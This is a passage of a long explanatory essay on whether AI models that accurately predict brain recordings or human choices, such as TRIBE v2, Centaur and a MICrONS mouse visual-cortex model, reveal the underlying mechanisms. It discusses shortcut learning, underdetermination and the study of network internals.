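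These uses need different kinds of prediction. A test for early depression only has to find a pattern that goes along with the illness. A treatment changes the patient, so a doctor needs a prediction that remains true after the change. The Transmitter illustrates the difference with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. In an invented example, the drug helps 50 of 100 patients, and headaches occur in 40 of those 50 but in only 10 of the others. A program that predicts improvement from headaches is right for 80 of the 100 patients. If everyone also takes a painkiller that stops the headaches, the program predicts that nobody will improve and is right for only 50, although L-DOPA works as well as before.

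Surgeons learned to use ether as an anesthetic by trying it on patients and seeing what it did, without knowing how it worked. A model could in principle learn to stop seizures in the same way, from recordings of many people during brain stimulation. TRIBE v2 was trained on brain recordings from volunteers who watched and listened, so its training data doesn't show what such interventions do.

King hopes for earlier diagnosis, treatments suited to each patient and less dependence on expensive scanners. TRIBE v2 could help with diagnosis by supplying a normal response for comparison. But its unseen-subject layer predicts the same response for a healthy viewer and one with early dementia. To see how a patient's response differs from the norm, a doctor would still have to measure the patient's brain, using a scanner or a cheaper instrument whose readings relate to the scans.

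Zador's concession depends on useful predictions, which so far have been slow to reach patients. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) compared forecasts from 2014 with what had happened since. Mineault found that neuroscientists now have better atlases, tools and models, but that turning them into treatments "continues to be hard".

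## Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has found the mechanism

Tatiana Engel, then a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warned in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) that a model "can make good predictions about data and still be wrong". She described the assumption that a network works somewhat as the brain does if it accurately predicts brain recordings that were absent from its training data, and that studying one will therefore explain the other.

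Astronomers had this problem long before there were neural networks. In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth at the center of the cosmos and had each planet move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose own center moved around a larger circle. Astronomers predicted planetary positions with this scheme for more than a thousand years, and simple geometry explains why it worked:

position of Mars seen from Earth = position of Mars relative to the Sun − position of Earth relative to the Sun

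If both planets moved around the Sun in perfect circles, the right-hand side would combine two circular motions, just as a large circle with an epicycle does. Ptolemy's model and a Sun-centered one would then put Mars in the same place in the sky every night, so nobody could choose between them by recording where Mars appeared. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one theory.

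A different kind of observation ruled out Ptolemy's system. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which that system didn't allow. But the phases couldn't rule out another wrong theory, which Tycho Brahe had already proposed. In his system, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, so Venus would show the same phases.

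### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the astronomers' task to a transformer. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict each body's next position from earlier positions. In solar systems the network had not been trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the positions.

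The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet from their masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the distance *r* between them:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

A network that already relied on this law should need only a few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on orbits from our solar system, with the true force given at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a model that received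 the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found Newton's law every time.

The five formulas are probably not laws that the network uses. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, and if the predictions are bad, the formula may mostly describe their errors. It is safer to conclude that a network can predict positions almost perfectly without learning a representation of force that it can apply to a new task.

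The team found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to propose legal moves.

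Zador applied the orbit result to neuroscience in The Transmitter. A transformer might predict recordings from the motor cortex, which controls movement, without revealing what the circuit there computes.

The best reply to Vafa and colleagues is *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), by a Stanford team that includes Andreas Tolias. It traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighboring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained network had only a blurred map of space, too imprecise for it to compute *r* accurately. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise during training, which taught the network to correct its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received.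 When it received only two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost exactly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.999.

The reason two positions are enough is visible in a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. That part is easy, so the network only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 past positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Liu and colleagues found that the dimensions of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network with the long window (R² of about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about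 0.9).

The network with the long window also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A researcher who picked the more accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that learned ellipses over the one that learned forces. This is stronger evidence against inferring mechanism from accurate prediction than the original result, which a critic could blame on a badly designed network.

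Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose transformer can find the right physical quantity with very little help. But they tried a window of two positions because Newton's law needs only two, and they looked for forces because physicists already knew that forces matter. Nobody has comparable knowledge about most of the brain.

### Many models for the same neurons

Brain recordings are much noisier and scarcer than simulated orbits. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, studied these conditions with simulated data, so they knew the mechanism that had produced it. Their simulated neuron's firing depends on a hidden state, which moves like a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, rolling downhill while random pushes knock it about. Each valley is a level of activity at which the neuron tends to stay. The number of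 valleys is therefore part of the mechanism, because activity fluctuates around a single level if there is one valley and switches between levels if there are two.

Genkin and Engel then tried to recover the landscape from the neuron's pulses alone. Their program adjusted its estimate step by step to fit the pulses better. The estimate often came close to the true shape partway through, but later steps added extra dips that fitted chance patterns in the data.

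Researchers normally guard against this by choosing the version that best predicts held-out data. That didn't work reliably here because the extra dips hardly changed the predictions. The score on held-out data stayed nearly flat over a long series of steps while the landscape kept changing, so chance patterns in that data determined which version scored best. In some simulated datasets the chosen version matched the true landscape, but in others it had valleys that the true landscape lacked.

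The paper's main result is that models with different landscapes predicted almost equally well, so their ranking by predictive accuracy had little to do with which of them was right. Statisticians call such near-ties between different models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Nautilus reports a more dramatic finding, that the strongest predictors were sometimes the furthest from the true system.

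*An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex* reports a related mismatch in real recordings from an area that helps prepare movements. More complex models predicted held-out neural activity better than simple ones, but they did not account for the animals' behavior any better and revealed less structure in the activity.

Unlike the orbit problem, this one goes away with enough data. When Genkin and Engel generated fresh pulses at every step, to imitate an unlimited recording, the program reliably recovered the true landscape. For real recordings, they proposed splitting the data in half, fitting each half separately and comparing landscapes of equal complexity. Valleys that come from the neuron should appear in both halves, unlike those that come from noise. They applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity alternates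 between vigorous and faint episodes. They found two valleys, which is evidence that the neurons switch between two states.

Splitting the data only catches noise, though. If a misleading pattern is present in both halves, the comparison will confirm it.

### Word length and the auditory cortex

Longer written words usually contain more speech sounds. Toneva's group showed that this link can make a network that has processed only text look like a model of hearing.

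*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) used fMRI scans of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. Features from three text networks, including BERT and GPT-2, predicted activity in the listeners' early auditory cortex well, even though this area processes the sounds of speech and the networks had no direct information about those sounds.

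A made-up example shows how such a score can arise. Suppose activity in an auditory region correlates at 0.5 with the number of speech sounds in each stretch of a story, and the number of letters correlates at 0.8 with the number of sounds. If letters are related to the region's activity only through the sounds, the two correlations multiply:

score from letters alone = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

A model that only counts letters scores four fifths as high as a model that counts sounds. Testing it on new stories won't reveal that it is counting letters instead of sounds, because longer words have more sounds in those stories too. AI researchers use the term shortcut learning when a model succeeds by relying on something that happens to go along with the right answer. Held-out data protect against chance patterns in the training set, but a shortcut works just as well in held-out data from the same source.

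Oota and colleagues tested for the shortcut by removing it. They estimated how much of each network feature they could predict from simple properties such as the number of letters, subtracted that part, and fitted the encoding model again to what remained. In the example, a model that only counts letters would have nothing left. A model that counts sounds would keep the part of its score that letters can't account for:

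(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.40) / √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.30

The real results followed this pattern. After the subtraction, the text networks lost almost all their ability to predict early auditory cortex. Two networks trained on speech, Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper, still predicted it, so their features contain further information about how that area processes sound.

The outcome was the reverse in the language areas of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes, where the text networks kept most of their score. The speech networks had also predicted these areas well at first, but their score fell to chance once the researchers removed simple properties of the speech. Earlier studies had treated such scores as a sign that speech networks process language like the brain does, but Oota and colleagues argue that those similarities were largely due to low-level information.

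The method is limited because it removes only linear relations and also takes out anything that varies with word length. Long words tend to be rare, for example, so subtracting the letter count removes some information about rarity. A drop in the score shows that the network could have reached the original score with word length alone, but the brain area may respond to something else that varies with word length, since listeners in a scanner hear the words without seeing their letters.

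Later studies have checked for other shortcuts. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) predicted brain activity from attributions, which measure how much each part of the preceding text influences a language model's output. The predictions were best in the primary auditory cortex, so the researchers suspected a simple acoustic cause. But the attributions explained activity that acoustic properties could not, both there and in higher-order regions. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the layers of language models with the brain's response over time after each word. The models included Llama-3.2-3B, the text network inside TRIBE v2. If the match came only from easily predicted words, it should have been weak for surprising ones. The researchers grouped the words by predictability and found that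 predictability alone did not explain the match.

These results are encouraging for people who use language models to study the brain, but each control can only rule out a shortcut that somebody thought of. Toneva points out that the group noticed the letter counting because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. The same score in a region whose function nobody knows would not have surprised anyone.

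### Centaur and its critics

The most public argument about shortcuts concerns Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices rather than their brain activity. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model receives the data as text. In one task, a participant learns which trees grow best in two gardens, and the text lists each tree's leafiness, the key the person pressed and the points that followed. Centaur then predicts the next key press. It predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

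*AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from Helmholtz Munich, the institute where Binz and Schulz work, describes Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the team first called Centaur a unified model of human cognition and toned this down on publication. Pirolli calls it a "unified model of behavior sans cognition".

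*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Someone who has pressed J five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task. Even when the researchers removed the task from the text, Centaur predicted choices better than some of the models designed specifically for the task.

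Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three versions of this test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Given only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

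The test with the false instruction is weaker than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which showed that they weren't pressing J every time. A good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. Centaur also did best with the complete text on every task, so it was using more than the history of choices.

Other critics tested whether Centaur behaves like a person outside the original experiments. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such failures to the model's lack of the basic limits that human cognition has. A large language model can hold far more text in its context than a person can remember, and nothing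 in its task forces it to forget as people do.

Centaur's defenders can point to simulations in which it plays a task by itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses one that uses a two-step decision task to separate people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduced the human mix of the two strategies. It was building on its own earlier choices, so it could not simply continue a pattern in a real person's answers.

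The most thorough test of the shortcut theory comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the text in stages. For each stage they calculated how much of the model's predictive power remained:

information kept = (ln *k* − *L*(reduced text)) / (ln *k* − *L*(full text))

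*L* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and random guessing among *k* options gives ln *k*, or 0.69 for two options. If a model choosing between two options scores 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, it has kept (0.69 − 0.53) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about 84 percent, of its improvement over random guessing.

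That was also the actual average over 27 experiments when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur does not need them. The other results do not fit a pure shortcut, because the models needed information about what people saw and what happened after each choice. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the outcomes they received with vague placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points", the figure fell to −12 percent. With only the choice history and a minimal instruction, it was −26 percent.

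Part of the drop may come from the strange text rather than the missing information. A model that only lacked information should do no worse than guessing, provided its probabilities reflected its uncertainty. The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing, which requires assigning high probability to wrong answers. This suggests that the unfamiliar format also disrupted their predictions. Another limitation is that the team tested its own models, not Centaur. But it used 27 experiments instead of four, so its results are better evidence about Centaur-like models in general than the earlier tests.

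Oh and Gobet nevertheless deny that their models are theories of cognition, because the models don't describe how a person arrives at a choice. They suggest using the models to estimate the noise ceiling. If such a model predicts people's behavior much better than a psychological theory does, the behavior contains a pattern that the theory does not account for.

They also tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. In the original experiments, all 14 models had beaten the best language model that had not been trained on human choices, but only three did in the new ones. Most of the models had learned a lot about how people behave in particular experiments, but little of it carried over to others.

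### When a successful prediction counts as evidence

None of these cases makes prediction worthless as evidence about mechanisms. How much a success is worth depends on how likely a model with the wrong mechanism would have been to succeed too. In terms of probability:

odds after the test = odds before × P(success | right mechanism) / P(success | wrong mechanism)

Suppose a model is equally likely to have the right mechanism or to rely on a shortcut, and a model with the right mechanism always passes the test. If a model that relies on a shortcut would pass 90 percent of the time, passing raises the probability that the model has the right mechanism from 50 to only 53 percent. If it would pass 5 percent of the time, passing raises that probability to 95 percent. Predicting more orbits of the same kind is like the first test, because a network that fits ellipses can do it easily. Predicting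 forces is closer to the second.

Tests outside the training distribution are the best answer to the skeptics because they can eliminate models that ordinary held-out data cannot, even if several candidates always remain. The MICrONS consortium's model of the mouse visual cortex passed one test of this kind. It learned only from neural activity, but according to Serre and Pavlick, its weights also contain information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections. A shortcut based on the stimulus would not obviously produce that. Serre and Pavlick consider the agreement with anatomy partial and say it does not show how the circuit computes.

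Training a network to predict can also teach it real structure that nobody built in. Serre and Pavlick, who are otherwise wary of such claims, accept that language models, which are trained to predict text, learn parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words, and that these representations have a measurable causal effect on what the models produce. Othello networks, by contrast, learned only part of the board. A plausible explanation is that correct grammar is hard to predict without something like grammatical categories, whereas a network can predict a legal move from a partly wrong representation of the board. If so, researchers should ask how much of the mechanism a network needs to do any given training task well.

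Grammar is a property of language, so finding it in a network shows that the network has learned about language, but not whether the brain stores and uses grammar in the same way as the network does.

A defender of AI models can also object that traditional models have the same weakness. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives the stomach muscles of crustaceans. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, despite very different strengths of channels and connections. Neuroscientists also still disagree about one of Zador's examples of successful compression, the steady climb in activity before a decision. A 2015 study described in Nautilus proposed that the climb could be an artifact of averaging. If a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 pulses per second at a different moment in every trial, the average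 over many trials rises smoothly from 10 to 30, even though the neuron's rate never climbs gradually in any single trial. The field had no firm answer by 2022, and Engel's early results fitted neither a climb nor a jump.

The objection is fair, and neuroscientists shouldn't hold AI models to a standard that no theory has met. But the parts of a traditional model usually stand for something in the tissue. A physiologist who doubts the potassium current in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations can block it with a drug and see whether the pulse changes as predicted. None of TRIBE v2's 1,152 numbers stands for something in the brain that a researcher could block in this way.

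### The lesson for TRIBE v2

TRIBE v2 doesn't model how brain regions act on one another, so its features could at most match what each region responds to. The usual score on held-out films is weak evidence even of that match, because very different models can get similar scores. On the Human Connectome Project films, for instance, Zhao and colleagues' linear model and transformer-based network scored almost the same.

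Like word length, the number of words is a simple property that could help prediction. TRIBE v2's text features are sums over all the words in a half second, so they depend on how many words there are as well as on what they mean. A silence produces zeros, and fast speech usually produces larger sums than slow speech. The auditory cortex also responds differently to silence and speech, so the text features could help to predict its activity even if everything that Llama learned about language were irrelevant. The model's sound features may well predict the same region for better reasons, but the combined score doesn't separate the contributions of the different features.

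Researchers could settle this with the method Oota and colleagues used. They would remove the word count, the soundtrack's loudness and other simple properties from TRIBE v2's features, retrain the later layers and redraw the accuracy map. They would need to remove more properties for films than for spoken stories. A cut to a close-up changes the brightness and the amount of movement on the screen, often just as someone starts to speak, so any of these could predict a brain response that another caused.

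The simulated face localizer is better evidence than the film scores. It used silent photographs, so voices can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show which visual property of the photographs the model relies on. Strawa's checkerboard test showed that the model lacks the early visual cortex's map of visual space, even though it predicts that area's responses to films better than chance.

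TRIBE v2 takes its features from frozen networks that were trained without brain data. If the model shares any computation with the brain outside its final layers, those networks learned it, and an encoding score cannot identify which computation it is.

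## What can be learned by looking inside the models

A network that predicts brain activity is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can read every weight, record every unit at once, and switch off any unit to see what changes. In a living mouse, they record a sample of the neurons for an hour or so, and they can't undo most damage. So even if a high score explains nothing by itself, as skeptics argue, defenders of predictive models can dissect the network to find out how it makes its predictions, then test in animals or people whether the brain does the same.

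### A mouse model whose weights reflect anatomy

The best evidence for this approach comes from the MICrONS consortium's model of the mouse visual cortex. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched videos and could run on a treadmill. One part of the model uses eye position to calculate how the screen looked to the mouse. Another tracks the animal's state from its running and pupil size. A third part, the core, does most of the computation and turns the video into features that change over time.

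The team trained the core on about 66,000 neurons from eight of the mice and then froze it. For each new mouse they fitted only the other parts, so the same core features describe the neurons of every animal. The last part, the readout, connects those features to individual neurons:

signal for neuron *n* at time *t* = Σ *w*(*n*, *k*) × *c*(*k*, *p*(*n*), *t*)

Here *c*(*k*, *p*(*n*), *t*) is the value of core feature *k* at *p*(*n*), the place in the visual field that neuron *n* responds to, and *w*(*n*, *k*) is the neuron's weight for that feature. Each neuron has 512 weights, which Wang and colleagues call its "functional barcode". Neurons with similar barcodes respond to similar things in a video, even if they respond to different parts of the screen.

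Barcodes are worth studying only if the network has captured what the neurons respond to. To check this, the team showed moving noise patterns, unlike anything in the training videos, to mice and measured which orientation each neuron preferred. They then ran the same patterns through the network. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preference, the orientation the network predicted typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees.

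In another mouse, the consortium recorded more than 70,000 neurons, then sliced the same cubic millimeter of tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. The images showed about 500 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and the shapes of about 60,000 excitatory neurons. The network received none of this anatomical data, but its readout contained information about the anatomy.

The fitted positions reproduced the map of the visual field across the cortex, including its reversal at the border between the primary visual cortex (V1) and its neighbors. (TRIBE v2 has no usable map of this kind.) A simple classifier using only the barcodes identified which of four visual areas a neuron came from 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It also sorted neurons into 11 types, defined by their shape, with 32 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent by chance.

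The barcodes help predict a cell's type even when its depth is known. Wang and colleagues tested this because the types lie at different depths and the microscope's signal gets noisier deeper in the tissue, so the classifier might have been picking up depth from the noise. A classifier that received both the depth and the barcode did significantly better than one that received only the depth. The significance test doesn't show how much the barcodes add, however, and the classifier's accuracy was only 32 percent.

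In one companion study, the barcodes predicted detailed features of the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, for one class of cells in the middle layer of the cortex. In a second, they predicted which neurons had synapses with each other, even after accounting for how close their branches were.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* combined the model with the wiring data to study how a neuron's invariance relates to its connections. A neuron is invariant if it responds equally strongly to a range of different images. In the upper layers of V1, neurons that received a signal across a synapse tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent it. Less invariant neurons also formed more synapses. Measuring invariance requires testing a great many images on each neuron, which was impossible for the MICrONS neurons after the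 tissue had been sliced, so researchers tested the images on the model instead.

This is the best example so far of a foundation model helping to produce a finding about a real circuit. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed in 1962 that cells with rigid preferences feed into more tolerant ones, so the finding isn't a complete surprise. Nobody can recheck the invariances in the mouse that supplied the wiring, but the team had tested its method in living mice by showing synthesized images to the same neurons whose responses the network had learned.

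### What is still missing from the mouse model

Serre and Pavlick rightly object that such matches with anatomy do not reveal the circuit mechanisms by which the cortex computes. A mechanism would specify which cells excite or suppress which others, and how those interactions produce a preference for, say, vertical edges. The barcodes instead show that neurons with a certain shape tend to respond to certain features. They also cover only excitatory neurons, so an account based on them would leave out the inhibitory cells that restrain activity throughout the cortex. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion of The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models, that there is a link to be discovered between types of neurons and the collective activity of a population.

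Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the same network much as a physiologist would examine an animal. They showed it drifting gratings and flowing patterns of dots, recorded its units' responses at each stage, and compared them with recordings from the retina and V1 of mice.

The early layers contained a large group of units that responded strongly to everything. The retina has no such group. Units became more like neurons in the recurrent stage, where the network combines each frame with information from earlier ones. There, they preferred particular directions of motion, and different patterns produced clearly different activity. On a scale that averages four measures of similarity to V1, no early layer scored above 0.32, while the recurrent stage scored 0.53. The score dropped to 0.38 in the readout features and rose to 0.48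 in the final output.

The drop matters for the anatomical results because the barcodes are weights on those readout features. According to Bertram and colleagues, the features fall into tight clusters of near-identical responses, whereas responses in V1 vary smoothly. The network produces realistic output by adding up many of these artificial features. A barcode can therefore help identify a neuron's type without describing how the neuron produces its response.

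Bertram and colleagues call the network a "partial digital twin" and suggest changing its earliest layers to combine information over time, as the retina does, and its readout to use fewer, more mixed features. They tested only one model, with a small set of patterns. Still, they could identify which stage resembled the brain and which didn't, something the encoding score alone could not have shown.

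Researchers who study the inside of a network also need an exact description of it. In *Author Correction*, published in April 2026, Wang, Fahey and colleagues clarified several details of their network. The network used in the analyses is an ensemble of four, each with its own core and readout, and the software averages their predictions. One variant receives two measurements of the animal's behavior instead of three, and some layers differ in size from the original description. The researchers state that the results and conclusions are unaffected, and nothing in the correction suggests otherwise. But anyone who had rebuilt the network from the original description would have been studying a different one.

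Similar work has begun on hearing. Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a network on the responses of more than 3,000 ferret neurons to 42 hours of natural sounds. Deeper in the network, fewer units responded to any given sound, a pattern also seen in the auditory cortex. The deeper layers also separated the sounds into categories more accurately, although the researchers hadn't trained the network to categorize.

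### TRIBE v2's components and modalities

d'Ascoli and colleagues offer two analyses of their own model as evidence that it is interpretable. The first looks at the weights of the final layer for unseen subjects. They applied independent component analysis (ICA), a method that describes a table of numbers as a mixture of a few patterns that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. They asked for five patterns and compared them with five maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines published brain-imaging results by keyword. The keywords were "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual". (The default network is a set of regions that are active when people's thoughts turn inward.) Each pattern correlated highly with one of the five maps.

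The match is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose both the number of patterns and the keywords, and they don't report results for ten or twenty patterns. More importantly, ICA finds similar networks in ordinary fMRI data, even when people lie in the scanner doing nothing, because activity in the regions of each network rises and falls together. Any model trained to predict the scans has to reproduce this shared activity, so the patterns may reflect the data more than how the transformer works. Running the same analysis on the linear baseline would help settle this. The patterns also show only where in the brain the model's numbers affect its predictions. To learn what the numbers represent, researchers would have to find out which moments in a film make them rise.

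In the second analysis, the researchers retrained TRIBE v2 on text, sound or video alone, using data from the four *Friends* viewers. Video alone gave the highest average score and text the lowest. Sound did best near the auditory cortex, video at the back of the brain, and text in the language areas and large parts of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers then compared the full model with the best of the three single-input models at each place in the brain. The full model's largest gains, of up to 50 percent, were around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. The researchers conclude that the model captures interactions between the senses.

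A gain of 50 percent doesn't require any interaction. Suppose a region contains some neurons that respond only to sounds and others that respond only to pictures, and the two groups contribute equally and independently to the signal. The share of variance that a model can predict then doubles when it receives both inputs, and the correlation rises by the square root of two:

score with both inputs / score with one = √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41

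If text adds an independent contribution a quarter as large, the ratio is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5, so simple addition can produce the whole gain. Neuroscientists usually use "integration" to mean that the response to a sound and a picture together differs from the sum of the responses to each. Researchers could look for this in TRIBE v2 by running it on a clip with sound only, with pictures only and with both, then test the most striking cases by scanning people's brains.

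There is also reason to be cautious about this analysis. d'Ascoli and colleagues made a map in which mixed colors mark places that several inputs predict well, and they treat the mixing as a measure of integration. Text and sound mix in the upper temporal lobe, as expected, but also in parts of the ventricles. The ventricles contain no neurons, so the mixing there can't reflect the brain combining words with sounds.

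Neuroscientists learned nothing new about the brain from either analysis. Researchers have known for decades that regions near this junction respond to more than one sense. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the modality results fit what a neuroscientist would expect, though they also see "valuable insights" in them. Both analyses are still worthwhile checks on the model, because a model that placed language processing in the visual cortex would be useless.

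TRIBE v2 is also awkward to study from the inside because most of its computation happens in networks trained without brain data. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* instead examines networks trained only on fMRI responses from areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, written words or places. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as the best networks taken from AI. The researchers used prediction only to check that each network was good enough to study, and drew their conclusions from what they found inside it.

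### AI models as model organisms

Toneva wants neuroscientists to study pretrained AI models the way they study mice and fruit flies. Someone who builds a traditional model chooses which mechanisms to include and tests whether they are enough to explain the data. A pretrained language model already works, but nobody knows in detail how, so researchers have to find out what it computes, alter it and see what changes, as they would with an animal. For example, when Toneva's group removed a text network's information about word length, the network's match with the auditory cortex disappeared.

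Language models are a less reliable guide to the human brain than mice are. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, so a discovery about a mouse neuron has a fair chance of holding in humans. Language models share no ancestry with the brain, and Toneva acknowledges that they reflect neither anatomy nor evolution. A discovery about a language model is therefore only a suggestion about the brain until someone tests it there.

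Toneva proposes making the network a more suitable model organism through brain-tuning. Researchers take a pretrained network, add layers that predict fMRI from its activity, and play it the same stories or films that they played to volunteers in the scanner. TRIBE v2's training changes only the added layers. Brain-tuning also changes the pretrained network, so that its representation of speech fits the recordings.

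In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva did this with a speech network of 90 million parameters and the scans of six *Friends* viewers. Six people's scans aren't enough to retrain so many weights safely, so they left the original weights alone and learned a small correction to them:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

*W* is a table of original weights, and *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, a full correction to it would have about 590,000 numbers. Here *A* and *B* are only 16 numbers wide, so together they have about 25,000. The network can then shift its description of speech toward the brain's without losing what it learned from ordinary recordings.

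The model scored higher after tuning. Moussa and Toneva also tested the tuned model in a simulated experiment, playing it 32 passages of speech, each 18 seconds long, and versions too distorted to understand. It predicted stronger responses to the intact speech in the language areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, as happens in people.

For each of 30 brain regions, the model learns a list of numbers, called a query, that determines which moments of the speech it uses to predict that region's activity. Starting from the primary auditory cortex, the researchers moved repeatedly to the region with the most similar query. The path ran through the neighboring auditory areas and along the temporal lobe to the language areas of the parietal and frontal lobes. That is roughly the order in which the brain is thought to process speech, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the queries among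 the regions. Nobody had given the model this order, but it could have come fairly directly from the scans, because regions with similar signals are likely to end up with similar queries.

Toneva also reports that the group's brain-tuned models predict the responses of new people to new stories, using features that go beyond word length. After tuning, the order of the models' layers matches the stages of speech processing more closely. Toneva claims that tuned models start to process features of speech that nobody has identified yet. If so, researchers could learn something new by working out what those features are and looking for them in the auditory cortex.

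Brain-tuning could strengthen a shortcut as easily as a shared computation, because it rewards anything that improves the fit to the recordings. Toneva also notes that researchers don't yet know how best to map a network onto a brain, and that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual units of a network are often hard to interpret because one unit responds to several unrelated things. This happens partly because a network may have to represent more properties than it has units, so it spreads each property over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these properties. It rewrites the first network's activity as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it must be able to reconstruct the original activity. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at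 a time, each tends to represent one recurring component of the activity.

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied the method to a transformer trained on brain recordings, which by their account nobody had done before. The transformer, POYO+, learned from calcium imaging in the visual cortex of 256 mice. It is a decoding model, so it works from neural activity back to what the mouse saw or how fast it ran. For each moment it produces 64 numbers, ***x***, just before its final answer. The autoencoder turned these into 192 and kept only the largest:

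***z*** = the 20 largest entries of *W*(enc) × (***x*** − ***b***), with the rest set to zero

reconstruction of ***x*** = *W*(dec) × ***z*** + ***b***

Training adjusts the two tables of weights, *W*(enc) and *W*(dec), and the constants ***b*** to make the reconstruction as close as possible to ***x***. The best version accounted for 88.5 percent of the variance. When the researchers replaced the original numbers in POYO+ with the reconstruction, POYO+'s accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes fell from about 45 percent to just over 40 percent. Guessing would give 12.5 percent.

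In exchange, the autoencoder's units were easier to interpret than the original ones. A typical original unit responded to 90 percent of the 40 combinations of stripe direction and speed, while a typical autoencoder unit responded to 40 percent, or 16 combinations. That is a clear improvement, but 16 is still too many to call the unit a detector for a single thing.

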